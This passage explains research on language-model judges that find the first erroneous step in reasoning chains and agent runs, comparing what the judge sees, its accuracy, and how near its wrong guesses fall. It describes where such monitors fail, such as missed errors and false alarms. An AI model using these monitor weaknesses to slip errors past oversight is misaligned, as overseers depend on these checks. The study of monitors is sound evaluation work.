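A judge that has to stop a model while it is reasoning can't see the conclusion, so several benchmarks vary how much a judge reads at once. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), the original Who&When tests included judges that read the run all at once, step by step, or by binary search.

In the physics study, judges who saw only the steps so far did worse than those who saw the whole solution. Neither group was given the correct answer.

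| What the judge sees | Balanced accuracy | Exact step found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps so far | 0.614 | 19.6% | 42.2% |
| Whole solution | 0.637 | 26.1% | 38.3% |
| Whole solution and correct answer | 0.796 | 37.9% | 16.5% |

The first two rows differ in more than the hidden steps. Judges in the first row also decided on each step separately, and any objection flagged the whole solution, so false alarms could build up. One weak judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, flagged about 82% of the error-free solutions. The instruction to trust the earlier steps is another difference. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of hiding the conclusion. Asking the same question about each step with the later steps visible would come closer to isolating it.

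### How close the wrong guesses are

A judge that names the step next to the error may still be useful, but in a short chain even a random guess is often close. Srivatsa and colleagues measured how many wrong guesses fell within one or two steps of the error. The ranges cover GPT-4o's results in the three conditions.

| Wrong guesses | Within one step | Within two steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, grade-school problems | 53–61% | 78–85% |
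| Random, grade-school problems | 32% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, competition problems | 23–29% | 38–49% |
| Random, competition problems | 18% | 32% |

The researchers conclude that the models' wrong guesses are usually close to the correct step. That holds for the grade-school problems, whose solutions have a median of five steps. On the longer competition solutions, GPT-4o's wrong guesses were only somewhat closer than random ones. LearnLM's were much closer, with 62% to 67% within one step of the correct one.

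These percentages can also fall when a judge improves. When GPT-4o was given the corrected version instead of no solution on competition problems, the share of its wrong guesses that were one step away fell from 25.4% to 23.5%. But it made fewer wrong guesses, so the share of all its answers that were exact or one step away rose from 54.7% to 61.3%. The second measure is safer for comparing conditions.

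The physics study corrected for chance by comparing each judge's score with the score it would get if its flags fell on random steps. When judges saw the whole solution without the answer, counting guesses within one step as right raised their score by 11.1 points and the random score by 13.6. Whether or not these near misses counted, the judges scored about 20% of the way from random to perfect. So there is no sign that their wrong guesses were especially close.

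In ALFAgent's 30-step runs, only 26% of GPT-4.1's wrong guesses and 17% of Claude Sonnet 5's were within two steps of the error, compared with at most 14% of random wrong guesses. Most of the models' wrong guesses came after the error, and these were a median of eight steps late, so anyone using them to debug the agent would start well past the mistake.

Some near misses may reflect uncertain labels. The physics study had two independent sets of labels, one from physicists and one from a debate between language models. When both sets marked a first error, it was at the same step only 51.4% of the time. On the 19 solutions where both sets matched the final label, judges that weren't given the answer found the exact step 38.2% of the time, compared with 26.1% overall. Errors that both sets place at the same step are probably also easier to find, so disagreement over labels may explain only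 part of that difference.
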